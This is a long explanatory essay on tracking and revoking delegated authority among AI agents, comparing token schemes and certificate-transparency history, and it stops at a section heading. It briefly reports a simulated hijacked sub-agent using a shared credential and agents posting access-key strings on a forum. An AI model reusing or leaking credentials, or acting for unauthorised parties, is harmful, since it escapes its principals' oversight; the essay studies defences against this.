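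Under UCAN's revocation specification, a verifier keeps a store of revocations and looks up every delegation in the chain that an agent presents. When it finds a match, it checks whether the revocation's issuer also issued one of the delegations in the chain. Ana issued the first delegation, so she can cancel any link below it, including one that Booker created. Revocation is permanent, so correcting a mistaken one requires a new delegation.

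Zhu and Wang use the same principle for self-modifying agents. Each agent's record includes all its ancestors, and cancelling an ancestor adds it to a list that the ledger checks at every action. An offline descendant may not learn of the cancellation, but its next request will fail. OAuth token exchange is the exception, because cancelling Planner's token may leave Booker's working.

An agent may also have another route to the same authority. The UCAN specification compares this to having two cinema tickets, where the holder can still get in with one if the theatre cancels the other. If Ana gave Planner authority last month and again today, she has to cancel both grants. A log of root grants is most useful here because it can give her a complete list of the logged grants to cancel, as long as a monitor reads every entry.

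Refusing new requests doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose Payer has queued a $430 payment for overnight settlement, and Ana cancels her grant that evening. The queue may not check the token again, so the payment could go through. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are not enough.

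| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | It has accepted or attempted the request to stop | Sub-agents or prepared operations may finish |
| The agent's process exits | One program has ended | Queued messages and scheduled jobs may run |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Services may complete accepted work or accept tokens derived from it |
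| One service has no work pending | That service's queue is empty | A message may be on its way to another service |

They call the desired end state quiescence, meaning that the cancelled grant can no longer cause any new protected action. To reach it, a ledger first cancels the grant and fixes the list of messages in transit that depend on it. Each service then sets a fence, a point in its own sequence of events after which it refuses work that relies on the cancelled grant, and must account for everything it accepted before the fence. Finally, a verifier checks that every message one service sent has a recorded outcome elsewhere.

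The result can be quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a service does not reply, the result stays indeterminate, however long Ana waits. Even a quiescent result does not mean anyone has reversed earlier payments. Zhu and Wang ran 17 simulated cases without real service providers, and all matched the expected result. A late action was still accepted in runs that only requested cancellation or only cancelled the grant centrally. It was refused in runs that also set up fences.

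Ana can withdraw authority without listing the agents, but she needs a list of every service where they might have left work to confirm that nothing is still in progress. A log of root grants does not contain that list. It may show that Planner can book travel, but not which airlines, queues or payment services Planner's sub-agents have used.

### Cancelling one branch

Ana may want to stop Booker while letting Planner finish the hotel bookings. To do this in UCAN, she must supply the hash of Planner's delegation to Booker, which she has never received. Biscuit's revocation identifiers present the same problem. A payment service may also require the path of delegations that links her to that one, so that strangers can't fill its store with irrelevant revocations. Ana could let a monitor outside the chain revoke the delegation for her, but that permission would also have to identify the delegation.

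Even with the hash, Ana might not know which agents the cancellation would stop. Suppose Planner also gives a hotel agent authority to pay, and both Booker and the hotel agent give Payer authority for the same kind of payment. Cancelling the delegation to Booker removes one of Payer's routes and leaves the other. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority when someone cancels a delegation e in a graph G:

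```
agents affected = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a root grant. In this example, Booker loses its authority and Payer keeps its own. A rule that cancels everything below Booker would wrongly stop Payer, and a rule that works only within Planner's company would miss Booker's descendants outside that company.

The effects of cancellations also have to be worked out together. Payer has authority through both Booker and the hotel agent, so it loses that authority only if both delegations are cancelled. A system that works out the effect of each cancellation separately will find that neither affects Payer. In Liu, Yu and Jiang's tests on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one affected agent in about 21 per cent of 39,991 sampled sets of cancellations.

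They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, repeating each 20 times. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent that had received authority from more than one giver. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals of a delegation, cancelling everything below the chosen point gave the right result 35.7 per cent of the time. Cancelling only within one company gave the right result 49 per cent of the time, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed company boundaries. The workflows were set up for the experiment, so these figures don't show how common shared agents are in practice.

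A payment service that checks a full UCAN chain on each request can get the right result without the graph, because it refuses chains that include the cancelled delegation and accepts those that don't. The graph is necessary to know in advance which agents will stop, or when a system turns off agents' accounts instead of checking their chains. VERA lets an outsider check the answer, but it requires a signature for every delegation, a signed list of all the delegations each agent has accepted, and a signed roster of every agent with authority. The log in Ana's case contains only the start of the delegation graph.

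Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show that knowing everyone's current permissions would not fill the gap. Compare two versions of Ana's trip:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | Ana → Planner → Booker → Payer | The same, plus Planner → Payer |
| Agents with authority now | Planner, Booker, Payer | Planner, Booker, Payer |
| Root grants in the log | Ana → Planner | Ana → Planner |
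| After Ana cancels Planner → Booker | Payer loses its authority | Payer keeps its authority |

In Choi and colleagues' example, the additional grant comes directly from the organisation at the top, so a log of root grants would show the difference. Here the grant comes from one step lower, so the log would not show the difference.

The number of arrangements that look the same in a log of root grants grows quickly with the number of agents. Choi and colleagues consider agents in a line, each authorised by the one before, with optional direct grants that skip over some of them. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts, none of which changes who has authority now. The log would record the nine that start at the root but not the other 36. This leaves about 69 billion arrangements that look the same in the log but can respond differently to a future cancellation.

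The missing information would be easy to store, but someone has to collect it. For ten agents and one permission, Choi and colleagues' formulas give about 10 bits if nobody can revoke a grant and about 100 bits if they can. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. With the full history, it answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short summary, it never answered both correctly, because the summary was identical for both cases. Someone who has only the root grants would have much the same difficulty telling such cases apart.

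A system could avoid the uncertainty by letting each agent accept authority from only one giver. The delegations would then form a tree, and cancelling a branch would always stop everything below it. But Planner could no longer give Payer a second route to keep it working while Ana removes Booker.

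## Hand-offs that no token records

Even a log of every delegation would miss some hand-offs, because an agent can share authority without making a token. Booker can give Payer its credential, or it can pay an airline because Payer asked it to. Either way, the payment service receives a valid request made with Booker's credential, with no mention of Payer.

### Whether a system can stop holders from sharing

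A capability is a token that both identifies a resource and gives access to it. Since the 1980s, some researchers have claimed that capability systems cannot limit how far authority spreads, because anyone who holds a capability can pass it on.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this claim a myth. In most capability systems people have built, a capability is a reference that the operating system or programming language keeps track of. A program can send a capability only over a connection it already has, and that connection is itself a capability. Booker could give Payer access to the payment service only if Booker had a capability to the service and some path to Payer. The KeyKOS operating system confined programs this way.

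The claim is true, however, of capabilities that work like keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's real-world example is SPKI, the design whose approach UCAN follows. Macaroons, Biscuit tokens and OAuth tokens work the same way, because an agent can send them wherever it can send data. To confine Booker, its operator would have to control every connection Booker has. That might work for a program that only formats receipts, but Booker has to deal with airlines and other agents.

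If two agents can communicate, even a system like KeyKOS does not stop one from acting for the other. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe a forwarder, a small object that passes on every message it receives. If Alice wants to lend Bob her access to Carol, she gives him a forwarder and keeps a switch that turns it off. Bob never receives a capability to Carol, but he can use the forwarder as if it were Carol. They present this as a way to cancel access, since the switch also cuts off anyone to whom Bob has passed the forwarder. Any agent that carries out requests can act as a forwarder. Ana can forbid Booker to act for Payer, but no token format can enforce her rule while the two can exchange messages.

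In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that several proofs about capability systems were mistaken because they considered only how access rights were arranged. A grant log records part of that arrangement and nothing about how the programs behave. It can show that Booker has permission to pay, but not whose requests Booker accepts.

### What binding a token to its holder changes

Binding a token to its holder's key helps protect against theft because a copy is useless without the key. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a service that checks agents' tokens outside the language model and binds each token to one program's identity. It rejected stolen tokens and accepted none of 200,000 forged ones. One attack succeeded, as they had expected, because an attacker who could present the victim's identity could also use the victim's token.

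Binding does not stop Booker from lending Payer its key, or from making the payment itself at Payer's request. Surapani and colleagues point out that proof of possession does not show that a language model chose an action for an authorised purpose.

Sometimes an agent acts for a stranger without detecting it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro retell a well-known case about a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a billing file called BILL. A user asked it to save debugging output to a file named BILL, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler could have avoided this by using its own permission only for billing and the user's permission for the user's file.

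Booker could take the same care if it worked for both Ana and Ben, paying for each request with the token that came with it. It could not then spend Ana's money on Ben's request by accident, but it could still do so deliberately as a favour to Ben.

### Horton and the last recorded holder

If a system cannot stop Booker from acting for others, it can still hold Booker responsible for the result. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) designed the Horton protocol to do this, in response to the criticism that capabilities, which work for whoever holds them, leave no record of whom to blame.

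In Horton, each party places two kinds of object between its own program and everyone else's. A proxy handles outgoing requests and a stub handles incoming ones. Each is labelled with the party at the other end. Suppose Booker can already reach both Payer and the payment service in this way, and wants to let Payer use the service:

1. Booker's program sends Payer a message that includes its access to the payment service. Booker's proxy for Payer intercepts the message.
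2. The proxy asks the payment service to create an entry point for Payer. The request arrives through the service's stub for Booker, so the service knows who is making the introduction.
3. The service creates a new stub labelled "Payer" and can log the introduction.
4. The service seals a function that only Payer can unseal, and returns the sealed package to Booker.
5. Booker's proxy sends the package to Payer with the original message. Payer's stub for Booker can log that Booker sent it.
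6. Payer unseals the function and calls it with a reply box that only the payment service can open. The service opens the box and uses it to deliver the new stub.
7. Payer creates a proxy for the stub, labelled "payment service". The service now attributes anything that arrives through the new stub to Payer.

The reply box in step 6 stops Booker from posing as the service, because Booker cannot open the box. Sealing the stub for Payer would alone stop Booker from using it and getting Payer blamed, but Booker could still give Payer a counterfeit stub that seemed to come from the service. Payer would then blame the service for Booker's faults.

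Afterwards the service can cut off Payer without cutting off Booker. It also gets notice of the hop when it happens, before any payment, which it would not get with tokens made offline. The drawback is that every hop requires a message to the service. In a September 2025 mailing-list thread, *A thought on principals*, Karp wrote that assigning responsibility is "more direct" when certificates serve as capabilities. In UCAN, for example, Booker's signed delegation already names Payer's key.

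Booker could skip the introduction and share its own access with Payer, but the service would then "necessarily blame" Booker for whatever Payer did. An unrecorded hand-off therefore leaves responsibility with the last recorded holder.

Even when an introduction is recorded, Miller, Donnelley and Karp let the service blame Payer instead of Booker only if it has reason to believe that Payer is not Booker under another name.

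### The reply applied to Ana's trip

Suppose Booker holds a signed delegation for $800. It never delegates to Payer, but it makes payments whenever Payer asks. Ana finds a $430 charge for a flight she didn't want, and the delegation chain behind it ends at Booker.

The reply works fairly well for Ana's money. The payment was within Booker's limit, and cancelling Booker's delegation also ends Payer's access to Ana's funds, even though she has never heard of Payer. Planner's operator knows which company it hired and can ask that company for a refund. If Booker's company has to pay, it has a reason to keep its own records of who asked for what.

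Cancelling Booker works less well if Payer caused the trouble, because Payer can still make the same request to the hotel agent, and Ana can't warn anyone about Payer by name.

Some harm also cannot be undone. Miller, Donnelley and Karp say that assigning blame works well only where other controls have already limited the damage to what someone can repair. Their example is a wiki, where an abused page can be restored to an earlier version. An airline may refund $430, but if Planner had let an unknown agent read Ana's calendar, no refund would make the contents private again.

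The last recorded holder also has to be someone who can bear the consequences. If the chain ended at a key that Planner had generated that morning, cancelling the key would have no consequences for anyone, so Ana would have to hold Planner's operator responsible. She would have to do the same with a log of root grants alone, where Planner is always the last recorded holder.

Finally, Horton's designers chose not to make its records usable as proof to outsiders. The payment service could use its log to guide its own decisions, but not to prove to Ana that Booker had made a request, as it could with a signed delegation or invocation.

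### How agents pass credentials in practice

Blaming the last recorded holder also works better when each recorded name belongs to only one agent, but tests of popular agent frameworks suggest that parent agents and sub-agents often share credentials by default.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) tested others, including OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent.

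| System | Method | What sub-agents get by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | No built-in limits on delegated authority |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | No built-in limits on delegated authority |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | No built-in limits on delegated authority |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Tokens that work at only one server, but no narrowing at each hop and no record of the chain |
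| OpenClaw | Ran it | The parent's stored logins, and every tool except four for managing sessions |

These are defaults, and a careful developer can add limits. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. In their simulation, a hijacked sub-agent with a shared credential could take any of 8,100 possible actions, compared with an average of 1.5 with their service. The simulation gave the shared credential access to every action, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real deployments.

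Many tools also expect a single credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains that when a service accepts only one identity, a request involving several agents has to go out under one name or fail. A developer may therefore hide a hand-off unintentionally.

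Surveys of organisations point the same way. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts:

| Identity | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

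The answers add up to 174 per cent, which means that many organisations use more than one method. The survey had 228 respondents in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The figure in the title includes everyone who could not distinguish agents from humans "very clearly". Sixty-nine per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions to whoever or whatever started them.

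An earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), funded by Strata, another identity company, collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. It found that 44 per cent of respondents used or planned to use static keys for agents, and only 28 per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

These figures describe how agents identify themselves to services, not how one agent hands a credential to another. A blog post by The Nexus Guard, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, addresses hand-offs directly, citing a vendor's survey in which 45.6 per cent of technical teams used shared keys between agents. This second-hand report is weak evidence, though the number is close to Baron's 43 per cent for shared accounts.

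Credentials also reach strangers. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum where AI agents post, found 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts by 101 agents. The study identified them by pattern matching, so some may have been fake or expired.

### Whether a costly logging rule would make this worse

A rule requiring agents to log every hop would add overhead to recorded delegation but not to credential sharing. If the overhead were high enough, some developers might share credentials instead, and Ana could end up with a less complete record than before. This is a conjecture, since none of these tests or surveys compares hand-offs with and without such a rule.

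Some indirect evidence supports the idea that difficulty in setting up separate access encourages credential sharing. When Baron asked organisations how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 23 per cent said one to three days, 20 per cent said four to ten and 7 per cent said more than ten. Baron suggests that shared accounts may become "pragmatic shortcuts" when the work takes days, but this is an interpretation, and the survey did not measure the cause. Niyikiza uses the same reasoning to warn that strict depth limits may lead holders to share broader tokens.

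People take such shortcuts. In a survey by 1Password, which sells a password manager, 23 per cent of respondents said they shared secrets with teammates by Slack, email or another messaging tool.

Credential sharing is already common in frameworks without any logging rule, which weakens the conjecture. Framework defaults and services that accept only one identity probably explain more of the sharing than the delay and price of logging do. If a framework wrote the log entry automatically, developers would have little reason to avoid it unless it revealed a business relationship they wanted to keep private. A trial could test this by running the same jobs in one framework, varying the delay and price of logging, and counting how many known hand-offs were logged.

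Acting for others also burdens Booker, which has to stay available for every request, use up its own limit and take the blame for the outcome. In Horton, a recorded introduction can move that blame to Payer, so Booker has a reason to make one. A contract that held Booker equally responsible for Payer's actions with or without an introduction would remove this reason, so the effect of a logging rule may depend as much on who is liable as on how burdensome logging is.

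## How the web made its certificate sub-delegations visible

The web has had a problem like Ana's. A certificate authority can pass its power to sign certificates to another organisation, which can then sign for any website without telling the authority. For years nobody had a full list of the organisations that held this power. Browser makers gradually changed that, partly by making authorities disclose these hand-offs, but mainly by refusing certificates that were missing from public logs.

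### Intermediate certificates

Every browser relies on a list of root certificates from authorities approved by the maker of the browser or operating system. An authority seldom signs a website's certificate with its root key, because a thief with that key could impersonate any site. It keeps the root key offline and uses it to sign an intermediate certificate for a second key, which is used for daily signing. The second key may belong to another department or company. Each website sends its own certificate and the intermediates above it to the visitor's browser, which checks every signature up to a root on its list.

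Two optional fields limit what an intermediate can do. The path length is the maximum number of further intermediates allowed below that intermediate, like the maximum depth in an agent's token. Name constraints list the domains it may sign for, and work like a caveat.

```
Root R                  on the browser's list
  Intermediate A        can sign: yes    path length: 1    names: any
    Intermediate B      can sign: yes    path length: 0    names: example.com
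      Site certificate  can sign: no     www.example.com
```

If B signed a certificate for a bank's website, a browser that enforces name constraints would reject it. If B signed another intermediate, B's path length of 0 would invalidate any certificate issued under that intermediate.

An intermediate certificate with neither field has the same power as the root. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* (2013) compares such a certificate to a skeleton key for the internet. Browsers accepted any intermediate that led to a trusted root, even if the browser makers did not know it existed.

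### TURKTRUST: a hop that nobody intended

TURKTRUST, a Turkish certificate authority, passed on its signing power by accident. The company explained in a mailing-list thread started by Schultze (2013), *Turktrust SubCA abuse and MITM'ing*, that its staff had copied the certificate templates from the live system to a test system and added two that let a certificate sign others. They later copied the test set back, which put those two into live use and deleted three proper ones.

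On 8 August 2011, TURKTRUST's live system used the wrong templates for two customers that had ordered ordinary website certificates. Two days later an order failed because its template was missing, and the staff restored the full set. Nobody noticed that the two customers now held unconstrained intermediate certificates. TURKTRUST passed an external audit that November.

One customer had its certificate revoked before using it. The other, a public body in Ankara called EGO, kept its certificate on a webmail server for more than a year. On 6 December 2012, EGO copied the certificate and its private key to a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic. Such a firewall creates a certificate for each site a user visits, so that it can impersonate the site and read the traffic. It made one for Google's domains the same day. TURKTRUST believed that the firewall did this automatically once it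 held a signing certificate, but Schultze pointed out that in a demonstration of the product, the administrator had to turn interception on.

Chrome detected and blocked the Google certificate on Christmas Eve, according to Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors*. Google had built a list of its own sites' keys into Chrome, so the browser could reject a certificate that was otherwise valid. Most other websites had no such protection. The intermediate certificate had existed for more than 16 months, and it might have stayed hidden longer if the firewall had intercepted only visits to sites without this protection.

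Browser makers blocked both intermediates. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also delayed adding TURKTRUST's newer root for about five months while TURKTRUST had another audit. Mozilla left the root that had signed the intermediates in place, so sites with existing TURKTRUST certificates kept working.

When EGO copied its key to the firewall, no certificate recorded it, just as no token records an agent lending its credential. In *Revoking Trust in Two TurkTrust Certificates*, Coates (2013) worried that the customers had not protected the keys as carefully as an intermediate's keys require. Both had ordered ordinary certificates, so they had no reason to.

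### CNNIC and MCS Holdings: a limit that existed only in a contract

In March 2015 CNNIC, a Chinese non-profit overseen by the country's internet regulator, deliberately delegated signing authority to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, by signing an intermediate certificate for a 23-day test. Their contract allowed MCS to sign only for domains it owned or controlled, but CNNIC did not add name constraints to the certificate, so browsers could not enforce this limit.

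According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), MCS stored the key in what it thought was its most secure system, a firewall that could intercept traffic. When someone on the MCS network browsed the web, the firewall signed certificates for Google's domains. Google learned of them on 20 March, blocked the intermediate certificate in Chrome and alerted CNNIC, which explained the arrangement two days later. Langley (2015) wrote for Google in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that CNNIC had delegated its authority to an organisation "not fit to hold it".

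Mozilla already had a rule against this. Since May 2014 it had required every intermediate to be either technically constrained or publicly disclosed and audited, with disclosure before the intermediate signed anything. That month CNNIC had assured Mozilla that it complied and had listed three intermediates, all of which it ran itself. In 2012 it had told Mozilla that it never issued intermediates to third parties.

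Mozilla doubted that an audit would have caught the breach. The certificate's 23 days fell outside any audit period, so an auditor could have found it only by sampling old certificates later. The industry's rules required a quarterly check of one certificate or 3 per cent of those issued. Even if the sample had included this certificate, many auditors might not have reported it because it had already expired.

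On 1 April, Google announced that it would stop recognising CNNIC's roots. Chrome would still accept existing certificates on a published list for a limited time. CNNIC would have to log all its certificates publicly before it could reapply. Mozilla decided to reject any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later. Because CNNIC wrote the dates itself and could have backdated new certificates, Mozilla asked for a complete list of CNNIC's valid certificates and planned to publish it. A certificate that had an earlier date but was missing from the list would show signs of backdating, so the list served as a small, one-off log.

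Mozilla compared the two cases with two others:

| Authority | What it delegated | How the holder used it | Mozilla's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, 2012 | Two unconstrained intermediates, to a company that wanted to intercept traffic on its own network | As intended | Blocked both, and gave all authorities two months to find and revoke similar ones |
| TURKTRUST, 2013 | Two intermediates, by mistake | One customer's firewall intercepted traffic | Blocked both, and delayed a new root |
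| ANSSI (French government), 2013 | An intermediate, to another part of the same organisation | That part signed itself a further intermediate and put it in a firewall | Blocked the intermediate, and limited ANSSI's roots to .fr and 12 other French domains |
| CNNIC, 2015 | One intermediate, for a test | The holder's firewall intercepted traffic, against the contract | Rejected all new certificates |

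ANSSI's case is the closest to Ana's chain because it had two hops, and the holder of the first intermediate issued the second without ANSSI's knowledge. A path length of 0 on the first intermediate would have made the second useless. Mozilla restricted ANSSI's roots inside Firefox, which shows that a verifier can impose a limit the issuer left out.

### Log entries that include the chain

In Certificate Transparency, a log entry covers the intermediate certificates as well as the final one. Laurie and colleagues require whoever submits a certificate to include all the intermediates needed to reach a root that the log accepts. The log must store this chain and provide it on request, so that an authority cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of it. The log must also refuse any chain that exceeds a path length limit set higher in the chain.

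One logged website certificate therefore reveals every intermediate above it. An intermediate that has signed nothing can be missing from the logs, like a token that Booker has made but nobody has used. Such an intermediate is hard to exploit because browsers reject certificates without proof of logging.

Chrome has required that proof for all new certificates from public authorities issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple's software followed in October of that year. Firefox began to require it in February 2025. If MCS's firewall made a certificate for Google's domains today, these browsers would reject it unless it had been submitted to a public log, where Google's monitors would find it. A hidden intermediate has therefore lost most of its value, even if nobody has discovered it.

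A company that wants to intercept its own employees' traffic can still install its own root on its computers, and Chrome does not require logging for certificates under that root. Langley notes that interception devices normally need this set-up anyway. Companies therefore had a permitted way to do what Trustwave's customer had done, which probably made the logging requirement easier to accept.

### Disclosure in a common database

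Logs reveal an intermediate only through the certificates it signs, so browser makers also maintain a direct register. Schultze, who also wrote the Princeton post, had already spent about two years urging Mozilla to make authorities disclose every intermediate. Mozilla's 2014 rule accepted a web page or a bug report as disclosure. CNNIC's answer was three web addresses, which shows how little an outsider could do with some of these lists.

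Mozilla later moved disclosure to the Common CA Database, a register of root and intermediate certificates that other browser makers also use. Mozilla's policy now requires an authority to enter a new intermediate within a week of creating it and before using it to sign anything. The entry identifies the certificate and the audits that cover it.

An authority could still fail to disclose an intermediate, as CNNIC did. But different parties create the logs and the register through separate acts, so anyone can check one against the other. An intermediate that appears in a logged chain but not in the register is evidence of a broken rule, and no auditor has to find it in a sample. This check works only because browsers require the certificates issued under an intermediate to be logged.

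### What happened to the exemption for constrained intermediates

Some organisations did not want every certificate on a public list, because internal server names can reveal what an organisation is working on. Laurie (2014), in *I-D Action*, circulated draft text that would let a certificate authority log a constrained intermediate certificate instead of the certificates below it, and asked for comments from the authorities that had wanted this.

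Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2016), in *Certificate Transparency*, a later draft of version 2.0, set out the conditions:

1. The intermediate must contain a special marker stating that the certificates below it need not be logged.
2. Its name constraints must permit at least one domain.
3. Its name constraints must exclude every numerical internet address.

Without the third condition, an intermediate limited to example.com could sign certificates for any IP address, because name constraints on domain names do not apply to IP addresses.

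Under this proposal, a company with an intermediate limited to example.com could have logged that intermediate once and then issued thousands of certificates for its own servers without logging each one. Anyone could have read the limit in the log, and no certificate outside it would have been valid. The public would have lost sight only of the individual certificates within the company's own domain. This is the nearest precedent for logging a narrow grant instead of each delegation below it.

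The protection depended on every browser enforcing the limit. The draft allowed name constraints marked "non-critical", which software may ignore if it does not understand them. A program without support for name constraints would have accepted a certificate from that intermediate for any site, even if the certificate was not in a log.

Chrome's developers did not adopt the idea. In the discussion of their plan, *Announcement: Requiring Certificate Transparency in 2017*, a participant asked whether a logged, constrained intermediate could make the unlogged certificates below it acceptable. The participant was told no, because the first version of the standard did not include the option and the new version would not require anyone to support it. The participant replied that a recent draft still allowed it.

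Version 2.0, which the IETF published in December 2021, did not include the option. It requires every submission to include the chain, whether or not the intermediates have constraints. Hiding a certificate below a constrained intermediate would have worked only if browsers accepted the certificate without its own proof of logging, and Chrome's reply had already removed most of the reason to try.

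Mozilla made a similar change to its register. In 2015 it still let authorities leave constrained intermediates undisclosed, reasoning that these could not harm the wider web. Version 2.8 of its root store policy, in force from June 2022, ended that exemption and gave authorities until 1 July to disclose any they had left out.

The web therefore tried the compromise of logging the limit without the details, then withdrew it. The withdrawal does not prove that the compromise was unsafe, because a single rule for all certificates is easier for browser makers to enforce and website names are seldom sensitive. Ana's appointments and payments are more sensitive, so the same compromise could be more useful for grants to agents.

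### Merkle Tree Certificates: issuing by logging

Today, a log operator that has promised to include a certificate has a fixed period to add it, so a browser may accept the certificate before anyone can read it in the log. Merkle Tree Certificates, which engineers from Google and Cloudflare have developed, would remove this gap.

1. The authority keeps its own append-only log and adds an entry for each website that orders a certificate.
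2. It signs the root of a tree that covers a batch of entries.
3. Other parties, called cosigners, check that the log has only grown, and sign the same root.
4. The authority gives the website its entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures. Together these are the certificate.

An unlogged certificate cannot exist in this design, because a certificate needs an inclusion proof, which requires a log entry. The authority could still create a second log and keep it secret, so browsers would have to require signatures from cosigners they trust.

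The main motive is to reduce the signature data sent in each connection. Quantum computers may eventually break the signatures that websites use now, and the replacements are much larger. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a leading replacement, takes 2,420. Connecting to a website typically involves several signatures, including those from the logs. A browser that has already downloaded the signed roots would need only a short inclusion proof in place of most of them.

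In 2026 the design was still a draft in the IETF's PLANTS working group, and Chrome and Cloudflare were testing it on real connections. Google announced in February that it would develop this design and had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with the larger signatures in Chrome's root programme. It planned to start public issuance with a small group of log operators in early 2027.

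In Ana's case, the equivalent would be a token that consists of a log entry and its proof. Planner could not give Booker $800 of authority without logging the hop, because there would be no usable token until then. Planner would also need a connection to the log, so it could not delegate offline, which macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN allow.

### RPKI: delegations that verifiers collect in advance

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) makes delegations visible without an append-only log. It helps networks check who may announce a route to a block of internet addresses. Five regional registries allocate blocks of addresses to internet providers and other organisations, which can pass parts of their blocks on to customers.

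Suppose a registry signs a certificate stating that a provider holds 65,536 addresses. The provider signs another stating that a customer holds 256 of them, and the customer signs an authorisation naming the network allowed to announce them. Each certificate can cover only addresses that its parent covers, so authority narrows at every hop, as it does in Niyikiza's tokens.

Each holder publishes everything it signs in an online directory, and its certificate contains the directory's location. A network that wants to check routes starts from the five registries' keys, downloads their directories, and follows the locations in each certificate until it has the whole set. Each directory includes a signed list of every file it should contain, so the network can detect a missing file. The network's software repeats the download regularly and gives the routers a table of valid announcements.

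The verifier collects the certificate chains before a route arrives, rather than receiving them with the route. A delegation that the provider kept private would have no effect, because no verifier would have a copy. In UCAN, by contrast, the payment service doesn't have the chain until Payer sends it.

RPKI publishes the current delegations but does not keep a tamper-evident history of them. A dishonest directory operator could also show different files to different networks, which a log with witnesses would make easier to detect. Networks usually accept a route when they find no authorisation for it, because many address holders have never published one. A payment service could not safely do the same, because an agent could avoid the check by publishing nothing.

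### Where the comparison with agents holds

A root authority is in much the same position as Ana. The four cases suggest that promises and audits are a weak defence on their own. CNNIC gave repeated assurances, and TURKTRUST passed an audit three months after its mistake. Both problems came to light because Google kept its own records of the right keys for its sites.

Under both the logging requirement and RPKI, verifiers ignore anything unpublished, which gives people a reason to publish. Authorities log certificates because their customers' sites would otherwise stop working in Chrome. If payment services refused any delegation chain with an unlogged grant, agents' operators would have the same reason to log theirs.

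The number of verifiers is the first obstacle. A few browser makers decide which certificates nearly all web users will accept, and Chrome alone could set a deadline for the industry. Agents present their tokens to payment services, airlines, calendars and internal databases, each with its own operator and policy. If one airline required logging, Booker could buy from another. A large payment network might be able to set a rule for payments, but not for who reads Ana's calendar.

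Delegations between agents are also shorter-lived and far more numerous than the web's intermediate certificates. The web has thousands of intermediates, and many last for years, so Mozilla's one-week deadline works for them. The last token in an agent's chain, however, may be valid for only a few minutes. An agent could create that token, use it and let it expire before a log with a delay of several hours published the entry. MCS's certificate was valid for 23 days, and even that was too short for the audit system.

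Penalties may also be less effective against the operators of agents. Browser makers know the organisation behind each root and can threaten to remove an authority from their lists, which would end its business. But an agent's operator may be a small company that can start again with a new key. The threat would work better against large operators, or against whoever runs the server that issues Ana's root tokens.

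Finally, a website owner can recognise a false certificate by its domain name alone, and anyone can test whether a certificate chain breaks a published limit. Ana has no comparable way to check a hop from Booker to Payer. In a log, she would see two unfamiliar agents and a $450 limit, and she would have to ask Planner's operator whether the grant was part of her trip.

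## Requiring every hop to be logged

A payment service could refuse any delegation chain that includes an unlogged hop, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Agents could still make unlogged hops, but they could not spend money through them. This is the strictest rule that still lets agents make their own tokens. Ana could find every recorded hop behind a payment in the log, but the log would need many more entries and would have to be running whenever a new chain reached a service.

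### What the payment service would check

Ana's root grant would contain one more condition: every hop below it must appear in one of the logs she lists. Each agent would pass on the earlier grants together with their proofs of logging. When Payer asked for the $430 payment, the payment service would receive three grants: Ana's to Planner, Planner's to Booker and Booker's to Payer. After its usual checks, it would take four more steps:

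1. Read the logging condition from Ana's grant. Later grants cannot remove or change it.
2. Compute the hash of each grant.
3. Check an inclusion proof for each hash against a root signed by one of Ana's listed logs.
4. Refuse the payment if any proof is missing or wrong.

Niyikiza's six rules do not mention a log, so this would be a seventh.

The service could instead accept a log's signed promise to add the entry, as browsers do, but a token that lasts only a few minutes could expire before its entry appears. An inclusion proof avoids this because the log can produce one only after adding the entry.

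The rule would also give Ana the hash of Planner's delegation to Booker, which she needs to cancel that branch alone.

### Why the token must record each hop

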